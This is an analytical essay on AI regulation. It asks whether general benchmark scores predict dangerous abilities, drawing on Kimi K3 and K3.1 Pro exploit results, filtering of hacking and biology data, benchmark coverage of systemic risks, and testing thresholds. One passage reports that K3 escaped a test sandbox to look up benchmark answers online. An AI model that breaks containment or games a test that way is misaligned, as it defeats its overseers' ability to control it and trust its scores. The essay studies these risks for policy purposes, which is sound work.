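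The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If K3 learned partly from the answers of models that refuse to write exploits, those answers would have taught it a great deal about ordinary programming but very little about hacking. The estimate of K3's ability is uncertain because the two institutes had to rely on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' external safeguards for the test, so they compared K3 with what those models can do rather than what their customers can get.

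### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

The gap didn't last long. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built by giving K3 far more reinforcement learning across what Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as hundreds of fields. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises.

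Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for the other models in the table.

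| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the security data from K3.1 Pro's training doubled the share of hacking tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Even without that data, training the model to be better at programming and agentic tasks more than doubled its hacking score. This is stronger evidence of a link between general and hacking ability than a correlation across unrelated models, because K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model.

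Removing the data put K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in a different order for hacking than for general performance. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro beat DeepSeek's model and other open rivals on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. On Moonshot's exploit test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro also beat DeepSeek's model, but the released version scored below it.

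Moonshot argues that an open-weight release shouldn't raise the highest level of hacking ability available anywhere, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says open models help people who defend old software. Maier notes that the comparison with closed models comes from an internal test that outsiders cannot check.

In a later outside test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, the released model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. A model can therefore still be very capable at hacking when it is released, even if its developer has removed hacking data.

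### Removing biological material

Filtering has worked better for biology, at least in small models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after removing documents with knowledge relevant to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of this knowledge, but their unrelated abilities were no worse. Fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of threat-related text didn't fully undo the filtering, which was more than ten times as durable as methods that developers apply after training.

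The filtered models had lost dangerous information but could still use it when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. EvolutionaryScale's filtering of ESM3-open reduced some of its abilities with viral proteins but not with other proteins, so the approach isn't limited to language models.

Timing partly explains the contrast with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot started from K3 and could not undo what that model had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the beginning. The subject probably matters too. Much of the danger in biology comes from specific facts that a developer can leave out, but writing an exploit relies heavily on ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Larger models might also work out some of the missing biology from harmless textbooks, which models with 6.9 billion parameters are less able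 to do.

For a regulator, the biological result means that two models with the same general score can differ greatly in how dangerous they are because of what their developers left out. The general score doesn't reflect this work, so a developer who only needs to pass a general test has no reason to do it.

### What common benchmarks leave out

General benchmarks would hardly register such a change because they contain so few questions about dangerous subjects. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies named in the EU's code of practice. The benchmarks included MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; BBQ, which tests for social bias; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts.

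Prandi and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to do the sorting and checked its results against human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then linked the categories to the code's four systemic risks.

| Systemic risk | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
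|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on weapons-related knowledge and reasoning |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The last column is more informative than the percentages. Manipulation appears well covered only because Prandi and colleagues link it to false statements and social bias, and count ordinary factual questions as tests of a tendency to make false statements. More than half of the questions linked to weapons are included because the sorting model labelled about three-quarters of Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of an academic exam.

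The total is also somewhat inflated. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, but the study counts 115,700, which matches the full download, including almost 100,000 practice questions taken from other datasets. Removing these would change the percentages but not the main finding, because the categories with no questions would still have none.

Prandi and colleagues chose mostly general benchmarks and left out specialised tests of dangerous abilities, although their survey lists one biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their result is therefore evidence about the benchmarks that usually go into a general score, not about everything developers test.

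It also doesn't contradict the correlations that Ren and colleagues found. MMLU scores can predict hazardous knowledge without testing it, because models that know more about most subjects usually know more about dangerous ones. The prediction fails when a developer has deliberately changed what a model knows about one subject. Of MMLU's 115,700 questions, 29 concern offensive hacking, so if a model lost all of its offensive hacking ability and nothing else, its score would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points.

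### Generality as the hazard

Some people think regulators should worry about generality itself. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. A chatbot that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous. A system with all three traits could do most of what people do without human involvement, and people might lose control of it. Aguirre would impose the strictest liability and safety requirements on such systems.

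One argument for this position is that a regulator that tests only for known dangers will miss unforeseen ones. Moonshot's experience supports this argument. Maier says that nobody at the company set out to train K3.1 Pro to hack, and that the ability grew along with its programming skills.

Another argument is that dangerous tasks can require several broad skills at once. An attack on a company network may require programming, planning, reading documentation and writing a convincing email. Suppose a model attempts the 32 steps of The Last Ones, with an equal and independent chance of success at each step and no second attempts. Raising its success rate per step from 90% to 98% raises its chance of completing all 32 steps from about 3% (0.9³²) to 52%. A modest improvement in every skill can therefore greatly increase the chance that a model completes a long attack.

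The same arithmetic works in the other direction, because one missing skill can stop the whole chain. K3 could do a very wide range of work but failed all 41 of the hardest exploit tasks. This is consistent with Aguirre's argument, which concerns a combination of properties, but a regulator who adopted that argument would have to measure autonomy and intelligence as well as generality, and set a threshold for each. Generality has proved hard to define in the AI Act, and the other two are not obviously easier.

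A classification that treats generality as the hazard would also cover many models that pose little danger. GPT-3.5, for example, was very general but is unlikely to have helped anyone much with a serious cyberattack.

### Testing each danger directly

The alternative is to test hacking, weapons knowledge, autonomy and manipulation separately. Direct tests showed that K3 was weak at hacking despite its strong general performance, and that K3.1 Pro was strong at it despite the filtering. Such tests also make it possible to credit developers for removing dangerous material. The EU's scientific panel on AI is organising its advice partly in this way. In November 2026, according to the European Commission, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control.

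However, direct tests go out of date quickly. K3.1 Pro appeared three months after K3 and solved more than twice as many exploit tasks, so a regulator who had cleared K3 in July would have needed to test again by October. Direct tests also measure one danger at a time. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Its low exploit score from July would have been a poor predictor of that behaviour.

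A provider could also aim for a low score, as it could on a general test. Even an honest evaluation can understate what a model can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. An evaluator that wants to rule out a danger has to try harder to get the model's best performance, which makes the test slower and more expensive.

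### General scores as a first filter

A third view treats general scores, or even training compute, as a way to decide which models must take the direct tests. The AI Act works in a similar way, since providers of models above the systemic-risk threshold have to evaluate them for specific risks. Supporters of this view need to show only that few dangerous models score low, not that generality is dangerous in itself.

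How many dangerous models the filter catches depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. Suppose general scores and danger follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.88, similar to the figures for hazardous knowledge, and the regulator wants to find the most dangerous tenth of models.

| Models that must take direct tests | Share of the most dangerous tenth included |
|---|---|
| Top 10% by general score | About 66% |
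| Top 20% | About 89% |
| Top 30% | About 97% |

A threshold that selects only as many models for testing as the regulator expects to be dangerous would miss a third of the dangerous ones. Tripling the number of models tested would find nearly all of them. Testing a model unnecessarily also has very different consequences from missing a dangerous one. K3 had a high general score and a low hacking score, so testing it used some time and money. A model with a low general score and a high hacking score would not be tested at all. For instance, if the regulator had set the threshold at K3.1 Pro's general score, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would not have been tested for hacking, even though it did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test.

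The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to get around the filter. A developer who wanted a small model for hacking could fine-tune it on exploits without raising its general score much. The filter would also miss protein models like ESM3, which cannot take the general tests. Both kinds of model would need another trigger for testing, such as a rule that applies to any model trained heavily on dangerous material.

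Some direct tests cost little to run, which weakens the cost argument for a filter. AISI estimates that one full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices. Paying experts to build the networks costs more, but they can reuse each network for every model until the strongest models complete it. Tests of biological risk are harder to scale if they involve laboratory work.

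Speed is a better argument for using general scores, especially for open-weight models. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to release the model's parameters. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro appeared about a month after the release, when people had downloaded copies that nobody could recall. General scores for K3.1 Pro were available within days of its announcement, while the parameters were still private. A regulator with the power to delay releases could have used those scores to require a hacking test first.
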